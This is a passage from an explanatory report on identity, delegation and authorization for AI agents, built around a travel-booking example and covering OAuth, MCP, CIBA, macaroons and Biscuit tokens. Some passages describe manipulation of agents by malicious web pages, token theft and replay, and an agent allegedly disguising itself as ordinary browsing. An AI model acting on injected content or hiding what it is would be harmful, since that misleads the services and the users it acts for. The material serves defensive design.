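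Decentralised identifiers and verifiable credentials are meant to avoid the need for such agreements. A *decentralised identifier* is a name that anyone can look up to find the holder's public keys, without relying on a single central register. Some versions use a web domain, some use a shared ledger, and some derive the name directly from the key. A *verifiable credential* is a signed statement about the holder, for instance that a trade association has accepted the assistant's operator as a travel agent. The assistant presents the credential and proves that it holds the matching key. The hotel checks that the association's signature is valid and that the association has not withdrawn the credential.

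The hotel doesn't need an account with the association, and the assistant can collect credentials from several issuers. But somebody at the hotel still has to decide which issuers to trust. A credential from an association that takes a $50 fee and checks nothing can be just as cryptographically valid as one from an association that inspects its members every year.

| Method | Whom the hotel relies on | How a false entry comes to light | What remains unproven |
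|---|---|---|---|
| Web Bot Auth | Whoever controls the web address | The signature doesn't fit the keys published there | Whether that party is honest |
| A2A agent card | The company that publishes the card | A signature exposes tampering, but a false claim emerges only in use | Whether the agent has the listed skills |
| Registry | The registry's owner | The owner checks entries or receives complaints | What the agent has done since registering |
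| Federation | The partner organisation and its administrators | An audit or an incident exposes it, and the partner withdraws the identity | Whether the partner supervises its agents well |
| Decentralised identifier with a verifiable credential | The issuer of each credential | A forged credential fails the check, but only the issuer can correct its own mistake | Anything the issuer didn't examine |

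The hotel could combine these methods, using Web Bot Auth to recognise the operator and a trade association's credential to decide whether to accept a first booking.

### Proving that a visitor is human

Because unsigned agents can look like people, many sites ask visitors to prove they are human. The usual test is a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to be easy for people and hard for programs, such as picking out the traffic lights in a grid of photographs.

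This test was already failing before AI agents became common. In *An Empirical Study & Evaluation of Modern CAPTCHAs*, Searles and colleagues (2023) had 1,400 people solve 14,000 puzzles and compared the results with published attacks by programs. The programs were generally faster and more accurate. In *Breaking reCAPTCHAv2*, Plesner, Vontobel and Wattenhofer (2024) built image-recognition software that passed every challenge it faced from a widely used Google system. They also found that the system relied heavily on cookies and browsing history to judge whether a visitor was human, and Maya's assistant has both if it works inside her own browser.

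General-purpose agents did worse in *Open CaptchaWorld* (Luo and colleagues, 2025), a test in which people solved 93.3% of a varied set of puzzles and the best agent, using OpenAI's o3 model, solved 40%. That model dates from early 2025 and its successors are much more capable, so the gap is probably smaller now. A site could make its puzzles harder, but that would also turn away more people, particularly those with poor sight.

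In Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents* (2026), Dominic Forrest of iProov argues that a password or passkey alone can't show whether a person or an agent approved an action. He proposes checking for a live face at important decisions. iProov sells face verification and would benefit from this, but the weakness he describes is real wherever an agent can use a person's credentials. A face check can establish that the user was present when somebody approved a booking, but not that the user read the dates.

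*Personhood credentials* are meant to prove that someone is a person without revealing which person. Adler, Hitzig, Jain and colleagues (2024) set out the idea in *Personhood Credentials*. An issuer, perhaps a government, checks that Maya is a real person who doesn't already have a credential from that issuer. Her phone stores the credential. When a site requests proof, the phone produces a *zero-knowledge proof*, a calculation that shows she holds a valid credential and reveals nothing else about it. The phone also produces a pseudonym for that site alone. The site can limit each person to one account, and two sites can't use their pseudonyms to discover that they share a customer.

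Critics worry that an issuer will know who has enrolled, and that sites will start demanding credentials for things people can now do anonymously. Cryptography addresses part of this concern, since a well-designed system prevents an issuer from tracing where people use their credentials, even with the sites' help. But a government could still require a credential to post a comment.

Exclusion is harder to solve, because some people have no identity documents or suitable phone, and others have good reason to avoid registering with their government. Adler and colleagues suggest having several issuers with different ways of checking people. More people could then get a credential, but someone who enrols with five issuers may obtain five, so sites can count people less accurately. That is acceptable for a site that wants to stop one person from creating ten thousand accounts, but not for an online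 vote, where each person may vote only once.

People can also lend or sell their credentials. If Maya lets her assistant use hers, the hotel learns that a person is behind the request, but not whether that person is at the keyboard. This may still be enough to keep out mass fake bookings.

Some people can use websites only through an agent. In *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, Flanagan (2026) gives the example of someone who needs help with websites because of a disability. A site that admits only people acting for themselves would shut that person out.

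Flanagan is also concerned about what agents reveal about their users. A visit to an airline's website shows that someone may want to fly, but an agent's instructions might include a medical condition, a price limit and a job interview that the traveller is keeping from their employer. A site can identify an agent as software without identifying its user, but the information that sites exchange to establish trust could be used to track a person across sites. If the operator signs for all its customers with one key, the hotel learns only which assistant Maya uses. If each customer has a separate key, the hotel can block one troublesome customer, but hotels and airlines can also compare records to recognise Maya across their sites.

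### When the user says yes and the site says no

Suppose the hotel recognises Maya's assistant and doesn't want it, but Maya has an account there and has told the assistant to use that account. *Amazon v. Perplexity* concerns this situation. Amazon sued in November 2025 over Comet, Perplexity's web browser, whose built-in agent can shop in a customer's Amazon account. Amazon said it had told Perplexity to stop and that Comet had disguised the agent's visits as ordinary Chrome browsing. Perplexity replied that the agent acts for the customer and should have the same access as the customer.

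Amazon relied partly on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a US law against entering a computer without authorization. It is unclear whose authorization counts, the user's or the website's. In 2016 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, decided a similar dispute, *Facebook v. Power Ventures*. Facebook users had let Power Ventures into their accounts, but the court held that the company broke the law by continuing after Facebook sent it a letter telling it to stop.

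In March 2026 a federal district judge in California, Maxine Chesney, granted Amazon a preliminary injunction. She found strong evidence that Comet entered password-protected accounts with the customers' permission but without Amazon's. The Ninth Circuit paused her order later that month. Both decisions came early in the case, and later rulings may have replaced them.

Perplexity's argument is somewhat persuasive because Amazon already lets customers use any browser to access their accounts, and it isn't obvious why a browser that clicks for them should be different. Amazon also has a commercial reason to object because, as Flanagan points out, an agent that compares prices and buys without anyone seeing an advertisement threatens some existing businesses. But a company that can't refuse an agent has little protection if the agent makes expensive mistakes in its shop, and the problem is worse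 if the agent hides what it is.

If Chesney's approach prevails, Maya's permission will be necessary but not enough for her agent to use a site. An operator that signs its agent's requests would make the agent easier for sites to block, and one that disguises its agent would risk a lawsuit. If Perplexity's approach prevails, sites will have more reason to insist that agents identify themselves, because they will have to manage agents they can't ban outright.

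### Adapting existing standards or building new ones

NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence has probably held the largest public consultation on these questions so far. In its February 2026 concept paper, Booth and colleagues said the centre planned to build and test example systems from commercially available products. Besides OAuth and SPIFFE, their candidate standards included SCIM, which creates and removes accounts across different systems, and Next Generation Access Control, which decides access based on the attributes of users and data. They also asked basic questions, such as what information an agent's identity should contain and whether it should change with each task.

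The centre received about 650 responses by email, most with dozens of pages of attachments, according to Biometric Update's report of a talk by Ryan Galluzzo, who leads NIST's identity programme. Galluzzo said standards are normally much more mature when the centre starts this kind of work. One early result was that the project now covers consumer uses as well as agents inside companies, which brings it closer to Maya's situation. The centre has also published a summary of the comments, and NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* says that it will now take feedback continuously. ("SI", for "super intelligence", is the US government's new term for AI.)

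Galluzzo described a split between people who want standards to evolve and a smaller group who want something revolutionary. This covers only those who chose to write, and some of them have products to promote. SpruceID, for instance, builds software for verifiable credentials and says in its *Comments on Concept Paper* (2026) that its experience can be adapted to agents. Another respondent, astral100 (2026), accepts the concept paper's standards for use inside companies but wants NIST to add decentralised identifiers for open networks. astral100 cites the AT Protocol, which underlies the social network Bluesky, as a working example.

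In its August post, NIST argues for evolving existing standards because bad practices such as leaving long-lived keys in files are old, and those standards already have remedies for many of them. A new protocol would not make anyone apply those remedies. The OpenID Foundation (2026) also attributes part of the problem to deployment. Users and agents expect detailed answers from access systems that are still maturing, and the systems organisations have installed fall short of those expectations.

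In a comment under NIST's post, the company Hushmesh argues that an agent inherits the weaknesses of the organisation that runs it, including those in its administrators and key management. When agents from several organisations work together, the hotel depends on all of those organisations without being able to inspect any of them. Hushmesh, which has been developing its own alternative, calls for a new design with cryptographic links that would make these dependencies visible.

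This fairly describes the hotel's position when a request comes from Maya through two companies. The proposed remedy is less convincing, because a cryptographic link can show the hotel that the travel company vouched for its agent, but not that the company was careful.

The Technology Policy Institute reviewed responses to a separate NIST request on agent security and found a consensus that NIST's digital identity guidelines are the right foundation but incomplete for agents.

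NIST published its own principles on 27 October 2026 in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth et al., 2026). Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* (2026) summarises the ten tenets. Every agent should have its own identity, which others can trace to whoever launched it. Its access should be limited, temporary and easy to withdraw, with people involved when the stakes rise. Its permissions should be kept separate from its decisions about what to try, and it should leave a record that it can't alter. NIST favours building on current standards and technology, but acknowledges that they don't yet fully meet every tenet. Its planned practice guide will have to show how far these can meet the tenets.

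Engineers were still working on a more basic problem at IETF 127, held in San Francisco in November 2026. Flanagan reports that the OAuth working group and the group responsible for workload identity across systems held a joint session on OAuth's client identifiers. People have often used these identifiers without making clear whether an identifier refers to a piece of software or to one running copy of it. Agents make that vagueness harder to ignore, because an agent may create a second agent to do part of a task, and the people running the service then have to decide what they need to know about each.

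According to Flanagan, what identity a service needs depends on why it is asking, and sometimes it needs none. A service can check that an agent has authority for an action without learning who granted that authority. The hotel, for example, could accept Maya's booking on proof that someone will pay, and learn her name when she checks in. Such checks are hard to reconcile with NIST's wish to trace every agent to whoever launched it, unless tracing is reserved for disputes.

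## How a person gives an agent authority

The hotel can recognise Maya's assistant without knowing what she has allowed it to do. Suppose Maya already has an account with the hotel, and the assistant books the room itself instead of passing the search to the travel company. The quickest way to let the assistant in is to give it her password. She could also have the hotel's login server issue the assistant its own token. The booking would be the same, but with the token, the hotel's log could show that the assistant made it on her behalf.

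| Entry in the log | The assistant uses Maya's password | The assistant uses a delegated token |
|---|---|---|
| Account | Maya | Maya |
| Acting party | Blank, so presumably Maya | The assistant |
| Permission | Everything her account can do | Search and book |
| Action | Booked three nights for $630 | Booked three nights for $630 |

The assistant impersonates Maya when it uses the password and acts as her delegate when it uses the token. Jones, Nadalin and colleagues point out in *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* that impersonation can still be limited. A login server could issue a token that names only Maya, covers only searches and expires in five minutes. A service can therefore limit what an agent can do without recording who did it, and vice versa. The delegated token helps in a dispute only if the hotel's software logs the assistant's name.

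Sharing credentials with an agent also lets the model read them. In *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, South, Marro and colleagues (2025) discuss a traveller who pastes credit card details into an agent's instructions and tells it to stay within a budget. The card's safety then depends on how reliable the model is and how well it resists attack. They prefer that the booking service store the card and enforce a spending limit.

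Keeping the password from the assistant doesn't always prevent impersonation. South, who led both that proposal and the OpenID Foundation white paper, warns in the white paper that agents operating a browser by sight bypass the controls services built around their APIs. If Maya is already logged in at the hotel's website, such an agent can act as her without learning her password.

### Exchanging Maya's token for a delegated one

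Token Exchange, the IETF standard that Jones and colleagues wrote (RFC 8693), gives login servers a way to issue delegated tokens. At the hotel it would work like this:

1. Maya logs in, and the assistant receives a token that represents her, called the *subject token*. The token may include a field, `may_act`, that names a party allowed to act for her.
2. The assistant obtains a token that represents itself, called the *actor token*.
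3. The assistant sends both tokens to the hotel's login server. It also names the service where it will use the new token, lists the scope it wants and authenticates itself as a client.
4. The login server checks the tokens and its own policy. If Maya's token has a `may_act` field, the server can check that the field names the assistant.
5. The login server returns a new token. If the scope differs from what the assistant requested, the response must include the scope it granted.

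Decoded, the new token might look like this:

```json
{
  "iss": "login.hotel.example",
  "sub": "maya@example.com",
  "act": { "sub": "agent-7.assistant.example" },
  "aud": "booking.hotel.example",
  "scope": "search book",
  "exp": 1794345000
}
```

The issuer, `iss`, is the login server, which signs the token so that nobody can alter it unnoticed. The subject, `sub`, is the person whose authority the token carries, and the actor inside `act` is the party using that authority. The audience, `aud`, is the service the token is for, and any other service should reject it. The scope allows searching and booking but not, for instance, changing Maya's home address. The expiry time, `exp`, is given in seconds since the start of 1970 and here is 21:10 UTC on 10 November 2026.

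The actor token is optional. In the standard's example of an exchange without one, the new token names only the user, which is impersonation. A developer can therefore adopt Token Exchange and still leave the hotel with the same log entry as if the agent had logged in with the user's password. The standard also lets each login server decide whether clients must authenticate. If the hotel's server doesn't require it, a thief who steals one token can exchange it for others.

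McGuinness (2026) says in an individual draft, *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, that existing specifications don't represent delegated actors consistently across token types, so companies rely on their own conventions for naming an actor in a token. McGuinness proposes separating the client's registration from both the person who gives authority and the actor who exercises it. This would help with an assistant that runs as hundreds of copies, because the registration could identify the product while the actor field identified one copy.

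### Writing the $900 limit into the grant

The scope `search book` covers a $6,300 suite as well as a $630 room. A scope is only a string of text, so the hotel could define `book-under-900`, but it would need another string for every budget a customer might choose.

Lodderstedt, Richer and Campbell, in *OAuth 2.0 Rich Authorization Requests*, add a structured field called `authorization_details`. Their main example is a bank transfer of €123.50 to a named merchant. The bank's login server can show the customer the amount and the recipient before asking for consent, and the login server and payment service then enforce what the customer approved. Maya's request to the hotel could include this:

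```json
"authorization_details": [{
  "type": "hotel_booking",
  "actions": ["book"],
  "locations": ["booking.hotel.example"],
  "max_total": { "currency": "USD", "amount": "900.00" }
}]
```

The fields `actions` and `locations` come from the standard, but the hotel would have to define `max_total` itself. The standard's common fields don't include a spending limit, and the bank example states an exact sum. A login server must refuse a request that contains a type or field it doesn't recognise. This is sensible because a server that ignored an unfamiliar `max_total` would grant unlimited spending, but it means the assistant has to know in advance which types and fields each hotel accepts. *OAuth 2.0 RAR Metadata and Error Signaling* (Zehavi, 2026), another individual draft, points out that the standard provides no way to discover them, and proposes one.

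Suppose Maya approves $900, and the assistant finds a room and asks for a token limited to $630. This is a smaller request, but software that only checks whether the two requests match will find that they don't. Lodderstedt and colleagues acknowledge that there is no standard way to compare arbitrary requests, because each service decides what its fields mean. The hotel's and airline's developers each have to write their own rule for comparing amounts.

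The limit can also fail after everyone has agreed on its meaning. If the hotel checks each booking separately against Maya's $900 limit, the assistant can book two $630 rooms. The hotel can prevent this by keeping a running total, but that total won't include the flight. If Maya gives the airline and the hotel the same $900 limit, the assistant can spend $1,800 without exceeding either limit. She could allow $270 for the flight and $630 for the room, but she would have to choose those amounts before the assistant had looked at any prices. A trip-wide limit works better if whoever handles both payments enforces it.

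### The three tokens of South and colleagues

South and colleagues want a service to be able to verify that it is dealing with an AI agent, that the agent acts for a particular person, and that the person permitted the action. Their 2025 proposal extends OAuth and OpenID Connect, the layer on top of OAuth that handles "log in with" buttons. It uses three tokens:

| Token | Where it comes from | What it establishes |
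|---|---|---|
| User ID token | Maya's login provider, as in an ordinary login | Who Maya is |
| Agent ID token | The agent's registration with the login provider | Which agent this is, and perhaps its abilities and limits |
| Delegation token | Maya, who signs it | That she gave this agent stated authority, with limits and an expiry time |

The delegation token refers to the other two, for example by including their hashes, so a service can detect an attempt to pair Maya's permission with a different agent. It can also carry a summary of the task and an address where services can record what the agent did.

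In Token Exchange, the login server signs a statement that the assistant acts for Maya. Here Maya signs it herself, and her signature would be better evidence if she and the login provider later disagreed about what she had approved. However, she needs a signing key, which an ordinary password login doesn't give her. A passkey could serve as that key, as in Ganesan's design.

South and colleagues illustrate the agent ID token with a doctor's AI assistant that can read only text. It logs in to a telemedicine portal with ordinary credentials, and the portal gives it the full patient record, including a specialist's video assessment. The assistant makes a diagnosis without the video and adds a standard warning, which the doctor overlooks. If the token had listed the assistant's limits, the portal could have asked a person to review the video. This would work only if the assistant's maker had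 described the limits honestly and the portal's developers had written software to act on them.

Verifiable credentials could carry the same information and would let Maya disclose less of it to each service. South and colleagues prefer to combine them with OpenID Connect for now, because developers already have well-tested software for refreshing and withdrawing its tokens.

### Turning an instruction into permissions

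Maya gives her instructions in English, but the delegation token still needs limits that software can enforce. South and colleagues distinguish limits on tasks, such as "draft a financial report", from limits on resources, such as which folders an agent may open. They argue for enforcing the resource limits. Ordinary software can check a request against a list of folders, databases and web addresses without interpreting anything.

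In one example, a user lets an agent read and write files in the "projectAlpha" directories but not in the financial folders. A language model translates this instruction into formal rules that allow access to the project's directories and deny access to a folder called "financials2023". The user then reviews the rules, corrects them if necessary and approves them. The model doesn't enforce the rules, so an attacker who tricks the agent still can't make it open the forbidden folder.

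The translation in this example can also go wrong, because the user excluded financial folders in general but the rule names only one. If somebody later creates "financials2024" inside the project, the agent may be able to open it. The user could easily miss this during the review, because the rule was correct for the folders that existed then.

Maya's instructions would be harder to translate. Suppose she asks for a hotel "near the venue" and tells the assistant not to share her passport "unless necessary". A model could interpret "near" as within two kilometres, which may be fine in a city with a good metro but inconvenient in one without. It could allow her passport scan to be shared only with airlines, but some hotels ask for one too. South and colleagues recognise that such phrases depend on context and consider natural language too unreliable to be the only form of policy.

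Resource limits also leave much of the task unchecked. A rule that lets the assistant use the hotel's booking system doesn't stop it from booking the wrong month. Adding the dates to the rule would prevent that mistake, but somebody has to think of it beforehand, and writing a rule to cover every possible mistake would amount to doing the booking by hand. A malicious web page could also influence the rules if the assistant reads it before writing them, so it is safer to turn Maya's instruction into rules before the assistant starts browsing.

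South and colleagues describe the combined system as relatively straightforward to build, but they leave the accuracy of the translation step to future work. They make a strong case for enforcing rules outside the model, but it is still unclear how often a model writes the rules a user meant, and how often users notice when it doesn't.

### What MCP requires

MCP's developers have focused on the connection between an agent and a tool. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), part of the specification's July 2026 revision, keeps authorization optional, so a server that lets anyone in can still comply. The rules below apply to servers that use authorization over the web, while programs running on the user's own machine get their credentials from the local environment.

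Suppose the airline runs an MCP server that Maya's assistant has never contacted. The assistant sends a request without a token. The server rejects the request and points to a file listing the login servers it trusts. The assistant looks up one of those login servers and opens Maya's browser there for the usual OAuth login and approval.

Under PKCE (Proof Key for Code Exchange), the assistant must generate a secret before it opens the browser, and it first sends the login server only a hash of that secret. It reveals the secret when it exchanges the login server's code for a token, so somebody who intercepts the code can't use it without the secret. The assistant must also name the airline's MCP server when it asks for the token, and the MCP server must reject tokens meant for anyone else. Dissanayaka (2026) explains in *The Anatomy of MCP Authorization* that without this check, a malicious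 server could take a token it had received and use it at another server that trusts the same login provider.

Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) applies the same principle to requests the MCP server makes to other services. If the airline's server needs data from another company, it must get a separate token and may not forward the assistant's.

The July revision also addresses attacks in which a malicious login server tries to get the assistant to hand over a code from an honest one. The assistant must now record which login server it chose and compare that with the issuer named in the response. Model Context Protocol (2026) describes this kind of attack as more common in MCP because one client typically deals with many servers. The check is still incomplete because login servers are encouraged, but not required, to include their issuer name in the response.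 The developers expect to make this mandatory in a later revision.

| Revision | Main changes to authorization |
|---|---|
| June 2025 | A separate login server issues tokens, and clients must name the server each token is for |
| November 2025 | Clients can ask for more access as they need it and can identify themselves by a web address |
| July 2026 | Clients check who issued a response and keep each credential for the login server that issued it, and dynamic registration becomes deprecated |

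Parecki (2025) announced the June changes, and Model Context Protocol (2025) lists the November ones. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) covers the latest revision, including the move away from dynamic client registration. Zhou and colleagues found flaws in dynamic client registration in every server they tested. In the preferred replacement, the assistant's identifier is a web address from which the login server fetches a description of the assistant, including its callback addresses. An attacker who uses the assistant's identifier can't change the callback to a different website without also controlling that web address.

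This protection is weaker for desktop programs, which often receive the code at an address on the user's own computer that another program could also use. Dynamic registration remains available for login servers that don't support the replacement, and under MCP's policy, deprecated features stay for at least twelve months before removal. Servers with the flaws Zhou and colleagues found may therefore remain in use for some time.

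Some agents reach another company's service through a proxy, a server that many agents share. If the proxy uses a single identity with that company, Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* requires it to ask for the user's consent separately for every client that registers dynamically. The rule is meant to prevent a specific attack. Suppose Maya has already approved the proxy, and her browser holds a cookie recording this. An attacker registers a new client with the proxy and sends Maya a link. When she clicks it, the company's login server finds the cookie and skips the consent screen, and the attacker receives a code that gives access to her account.

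### What MCP leaves to developers

MCP doesn't define what scopes mean. The airline could offer separate scopes for searching, booking and cancelling, or a single scope for everything. If the server doesn't specify which scopes an action needs, the assistant should request every scope in the server's published list. That list is meant to contain only what basic use requires, but a careless developer might list every scope.

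An assistant that needs more access later can get it through a *step-up*. The server refuses the request and names the missing scope, and the assistant sends Maya back to the login server to approve it. Under the specification, the assistant should request its earlier scopes along with the new one so that it doesn't lose them. This prevents annoying failures, but the assistant's access tends to grow over the course of a task. After booking a flight and changing a seat, it may still have permission to do both, even though it now only needs to check the departure time.

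No step in this process checks whether Maya still wants what she approved. Dissanayaka points out that OAuth records consent once, while the agent may act on it hundreds of calls later in ways the user never expected. Dissanayaka leaves it to the software around the agent to check whether the consent is still current.

Tabata (2026), in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28*, argues that the July changes apply established practice to agents and that companies don't need a new model for managing access. In *MCP's Auth Hardening*, the security company Tigera welcomes the changes but says the specification still doesn't cover agent identity, delegation, audit or authorization of individual requests. Both can be right. A company that already manages access well can add those pieces with existing standards such as Token Exchange, but an MCP server can follow every authorization rule and still keep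 a log that doesn't distinguish Maya from her assistant.

### Getting consent when the user is away

An ordinary consent screen appears in the browser that started the request. If the assistant is working on a remote server while Maya is at dinner, it has no browser in which to show her that screen. Under *Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication* (CIBA), an OpenID Foundation standard, the consent request goes to her phone instead.

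The assistant contacts the login server directly and identifies Maya, for instance by her email address. The login server returns a reference number and sends a prompt to Maya's phone, which it already associates with her. Maya authenticates on the phone and approves or refuses the request. Meanwhile, the assistant either checks back with the reference number or waits for the login server to notify it. If Maya approves, the assistant receives a token. The request expires if she doesn't answer in time.

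Lodderstedt and colleagues allow `authorization_details` in these requests, so the prompt can show the hotel, the dates and the price instead of a vague request for access to Maya's account. The assistant can also include a short message to help her connect the prompt with the task she started. This matters because attackers already send people repeated login prompts, hoping they will eventually tap "yes".

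CIBA requires the assistant to have an existing relationship with the login server, and the server must know how to reach Maya. It therefore works for an airline where she has an account, but not for an unfamiliar carrier with a cheap fare. Maya also has to be awake to answer, which she may not be if the fare appears at two in the morning.

The assistant could ask for approval earlier by presenting a whole plan before Maya goes to bed. It might propose flying out on Tuesday and back on Friday, staying three nights within two kilometres of the venue, and spending no more than $900 in total. She approves the plan once, and software outside the model checks each later action against it. She is more likely to notice a wrong date in the plan than in a series of separate prompts, because the plan shows the flights and the room together.

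But the assistant has to write the plan before it knows what is available. A plan that names a specific hotel fails if that hotel sells out, while a looser plan leaves more decisions to the model. Approving the plan also doesn't give the assistant permission at each company. The airline's login server must reject a request containing hotel fields it doesn't recognise, so the assistant still has to split the plan into separate grants, one for each company.

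Companies can decide centrally which servers their employees' agents may use. Descope (2025) describes an MCP extension, Enterprise-Managed Authorization, that lets an employer do this through its login system, so employees don't see a consent screen for each server. This suits Maya's travel-expenses system, where the employer owns the data and so is entitled to decide. Nobody has equivalent authority over her personal accounts unless she gives it to a company she trusts.

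### Keeping credentials away from the model

However Maya gives her consent, the model doesn't need to see the resulting token, because an intermediary can hold it. The model produces a request to book a room, and the intermediary checks the destination, adds the token and sends the request to the hotel. A malicious web page then can't cause the model to reveal the token, because the token never appeared in the model's text.

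Many local MCP programs read credentials from environment variables, which are settings the operating system passes to a program. This keeps the credentials out of the conversation, but an agent that can run commands on the same machine may be able to print them. The intermediary should therefore run as a separate process that the agent can't inspect, or on another machine.

Credentials can also leak when a user first enters them. Since its November 2025 revision, MCP has let a server send the user to a web page in the middle of a task. If the airline needs Maya's card number, she can type it on the airline's own page, so it doesn't pass through the assistant.

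As with Ganesan's authenticator, the model can still misuse a credential it never sees. The intermediary also becomes an attractive target if it stores tokens for many customers, as Drift did.

### How much human approval is worth

Anthropic reported in March 2026 that users of Claude Code, its programming agent, accepted 93% of permission prompts. The rate could be high because users click without reading or because the agent mostly asks to do harmless things. To find out how well approval works, researchers would need to measure how often users accept harmful requests, for instance by planting some among the ordinary ones.

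Felt and colleagues measured attention more directly in a 2012 study of Android, finding that only 17% of participants paid attention to the permissions displayed when they installed an app. Those screens listed technical permissions before the app had done anything, so an agent's prompt that shows a price and a date may get more attention. It would still have to compete with the agent's other prompts.

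South and colleagues call this problem *prompt fatigue* and recommend asking the user only about unusual or sensitive actions, with fixed rules for the rest. They acknowledge that deciding which actions are sensitive isn't easy. If the software asks too rarely, a serious action goes through unnoticed. MCP's July revision removes one source of unnecessary prompts by allowing servers to question the user only while they are handling a request from the user's agent. That doesn't help if the agent makes hundreds of requests.

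The best argument for keeping a person involved is that some mistakes are obvious only to that person. The hotel and the airline can't check that Maya's conference is in March, but she will probably notice if her phone asks her to confirm three nights in May. Her confirmation matters little for a search, which is easy to repeat, and a lot for a non-refundable booking. Because frequent requests can tire her, it makes sense to save her attention for bookings she can't undo and have software enforce the budget, the list of permitted services and anything else it can check without her.

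The assistant can also reduce the number of decisions Maya must approve in advance by choosing bookings that can be cancelled. If it finds a refundable room at two in the morning, it can book the room and let Maya check the dates at breakfast. If the only room left is non-refundable, it should wait for her answer, even though the room may be gone by then.

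## How authority passes between agents and is withdrawn

Maya's assistant is allowed to spend up to $900 on flights and hotels. It buys a flight for $270 and passes the hotel search to the travel company's agent, which needs its own authority to book a room. If the assistant forwarded its token, the travel company's agent could also cancel the flight.

*Attenuation* prevents this by requiring each recipient's authority, meaning the set of actions it is permitted to take, to be a subset of the giver's. The assistant's set contains searches and any flight or hotel booking up to $900. It might give the travel company's agent only hotel searches and hotel bookings on the conference dates for at most $630. If that agent starts a helper to compare prices, the helper needs only hotel searches. If A0, A1 and A2 are the sets held by the assistant, the travel company's agent and the helper, the rule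 is A2 ⊆ A1 ⊆ A0.

In *Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026), the software around the agents computes each agent's authority as the overlap between what the previous agent held and what the new agent's role allows. This overlap always satisfies the rule. The travel company may normally let its agent book hotels and hire cars at any price, but the overlap with the assistant's grant contains no cars and no room above $630. The model takes no part in the calculation, so an attacker who manipulates the model can't widen the agent's authority.

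### Narrowing a token without asking the issuer

A *macaroon* is a token whose permissions any holder can narrow without contacting the service that issued it. Birgisson and colleagues published the design in 2014. It relies on HMAC, a standard function that takes a secret key and a message and returns a short code. Nobody can compute the code without the key or work out the key from the code.

Suppose a booking site that sells rooms at many hotels holds a secret key K. It creates a macaroon for Maya's assistant, and the assistant later adds two restrictions:

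```
s0 = HMAC(K,  "Maya, grant 481")
s1 = HMAC(s0, "price at most $900")
s2 = HMAC(s1, "hotels only")
s3 = HMAC(s2, "price at most $630")
```

Each code is the key for the next line, so s(i) = HMAC(s(i−1), restriction i). The site computes the first two lines and gives the assistant the identifier, the $900 restriction and s1. The assistant needs only s1 to compute s2 and s3. It sends the travel company's agent the identifier, all three restrictions and s3, but keeps s1 and s2 to itself.

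When the agent tries to book a room, the site starts from K and recomputes the whole chain. If the result equals s3, nobody has altered the restrictions, and the site then checks that the booking satisfies all of them.

To drop the $630 restriction, an agent would have to present s2. It has only s3, and computing s2 from s3 would mean recovering an HMAC key from the HMAC's output. If the agent deletes the restriction and presents s3, the check fails because the site would then calculate s2, which doesn't match s3. Deleting an earlier restriction also fails, because it changes every code after it. The agent can add "price at most $5,000", but the site still enforces the $630 limit.

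This protection fails if the agent gets hold of an earlier version of the token. The assistant still has s1, which it needs for its own work, and anyone who finds s1 in a shared log can use it without the later restrictions.

*AIP* (Prakash, 2026) points out a second weakness. Checking a macaroon requires K, and anyone who has K can also create macaroons. This is fine while the booking site checks its own tokens, but if fifty hotels check them independently, any of them could forge Maya's permission. The paper also considers macaroon restrictions too simple for time limits and budgets. That seems too strong, since a restriction can be any condition the site's software can check.

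*Biscuit* tokens use public-key signatures instead of the shared secret. The issuer signs the first block. Each block contains the public key for checking the next block's signature, and the token carries the matching private key. A holder who adds a block signs it with that private key, then replaces the key with a new one. The recipient never gets the old key, so it can't present the token without the added block. A hotel needs only the issuer's public key to check the chain, and it can't create tokens with that key. Holders write their restrictions in Datalog, a language for logical rules.

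The assistant could instead ask the login server for a narrower token through Token Exchange. The standard lets the server record who acted before by nesting one actor inside another, but doesn't require it. Prakash's objection that the new token has no record of the earlier chain therefore applies only when the server leaves this out.

| | Macaroon | Biscuit | Token Exchange |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can narrow the token | Any holder | Any holder | The login server |
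| Who can check it | Anyone with the secret key, who could also forge it | Anyone with the issuer's public key | Any service that trusts the login server |
| Whether the issuer must be online at each handover | No | No | Yes |
| When the issuer learns of a handover | When somebody uses the token at the issuer's own service | Possibly never | Immediately |

For one hotel booking, a call to the login server adds almost no overhead. Narrowing permissions offline, without that call, is more useful when an agent starts hundreds of helpers that each run for a few seconds. The disadvantage is that authority is harder to withdraw later from an agent the issuer has no record of.

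### The Agent Identity Protocol

Prakash's Agent Identity Protocol (AIP) builds on Biscuit, which defines a token but not how a hotel finds an agent's public key or where the token goes in an MCP or A2A message. AIP specifies both. A long-lived agent has an identifier based on a web domain, where its operator publishes a signed document containing the agent's keys. A helper that exists for a few minutes can use its own public key as its identifier, so nobody has to register it.

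Maya's trip might produce this chain:

1. Software acting for Maya signs the opening block. It allows flights and hotels, sets a $900 budget and an expiry time, and permits at most three handovers.
2. The assistant adds a block that names the travel company's agent and narrows the authority to hotels and $630. It must also give a reason, such as "room for the March conference", because AIP rejects a handover without one.
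3. The travel company's agent starts a price-comparison helper and adds a block that allows it to search for five minutes.
4. A service that receives a request checks every signature and every restriction in the chain. If any block tries to widen the authority it received, the service refuses.
5. The agent that did the work can add a final block stating the result and the cost. Its signature shows who made the claim. Whether the claim is true remains open unless the delegating agent or an outside checker also signs.

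Prakash wrote working versions in Rust and Python, about 2,000 lines together, and each accepts tokens made by the other. Checking a token for a single step took 0.049 milliseconds in Rust and 0.189 in Python. Each handover added 340 to 380 bytes, and a chain of five still took less than a millisecond to check. Adding AIP to an MCP call on one machine added about 0.2 milliseconds. In a test with two agents running on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash model, AIP took 2.4 milliseconds of a 2.7-second task.

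The cryptography evidently takes little time, but the test machine didn't have to contact other companies over the internet. A hotel dealing with an unfamiliar agent would first have to fetch the agent's identity document from the operator's domain, which could easily take longer than all the signature checks together. Prakash has not tested AIP with real users or sustained traffic.

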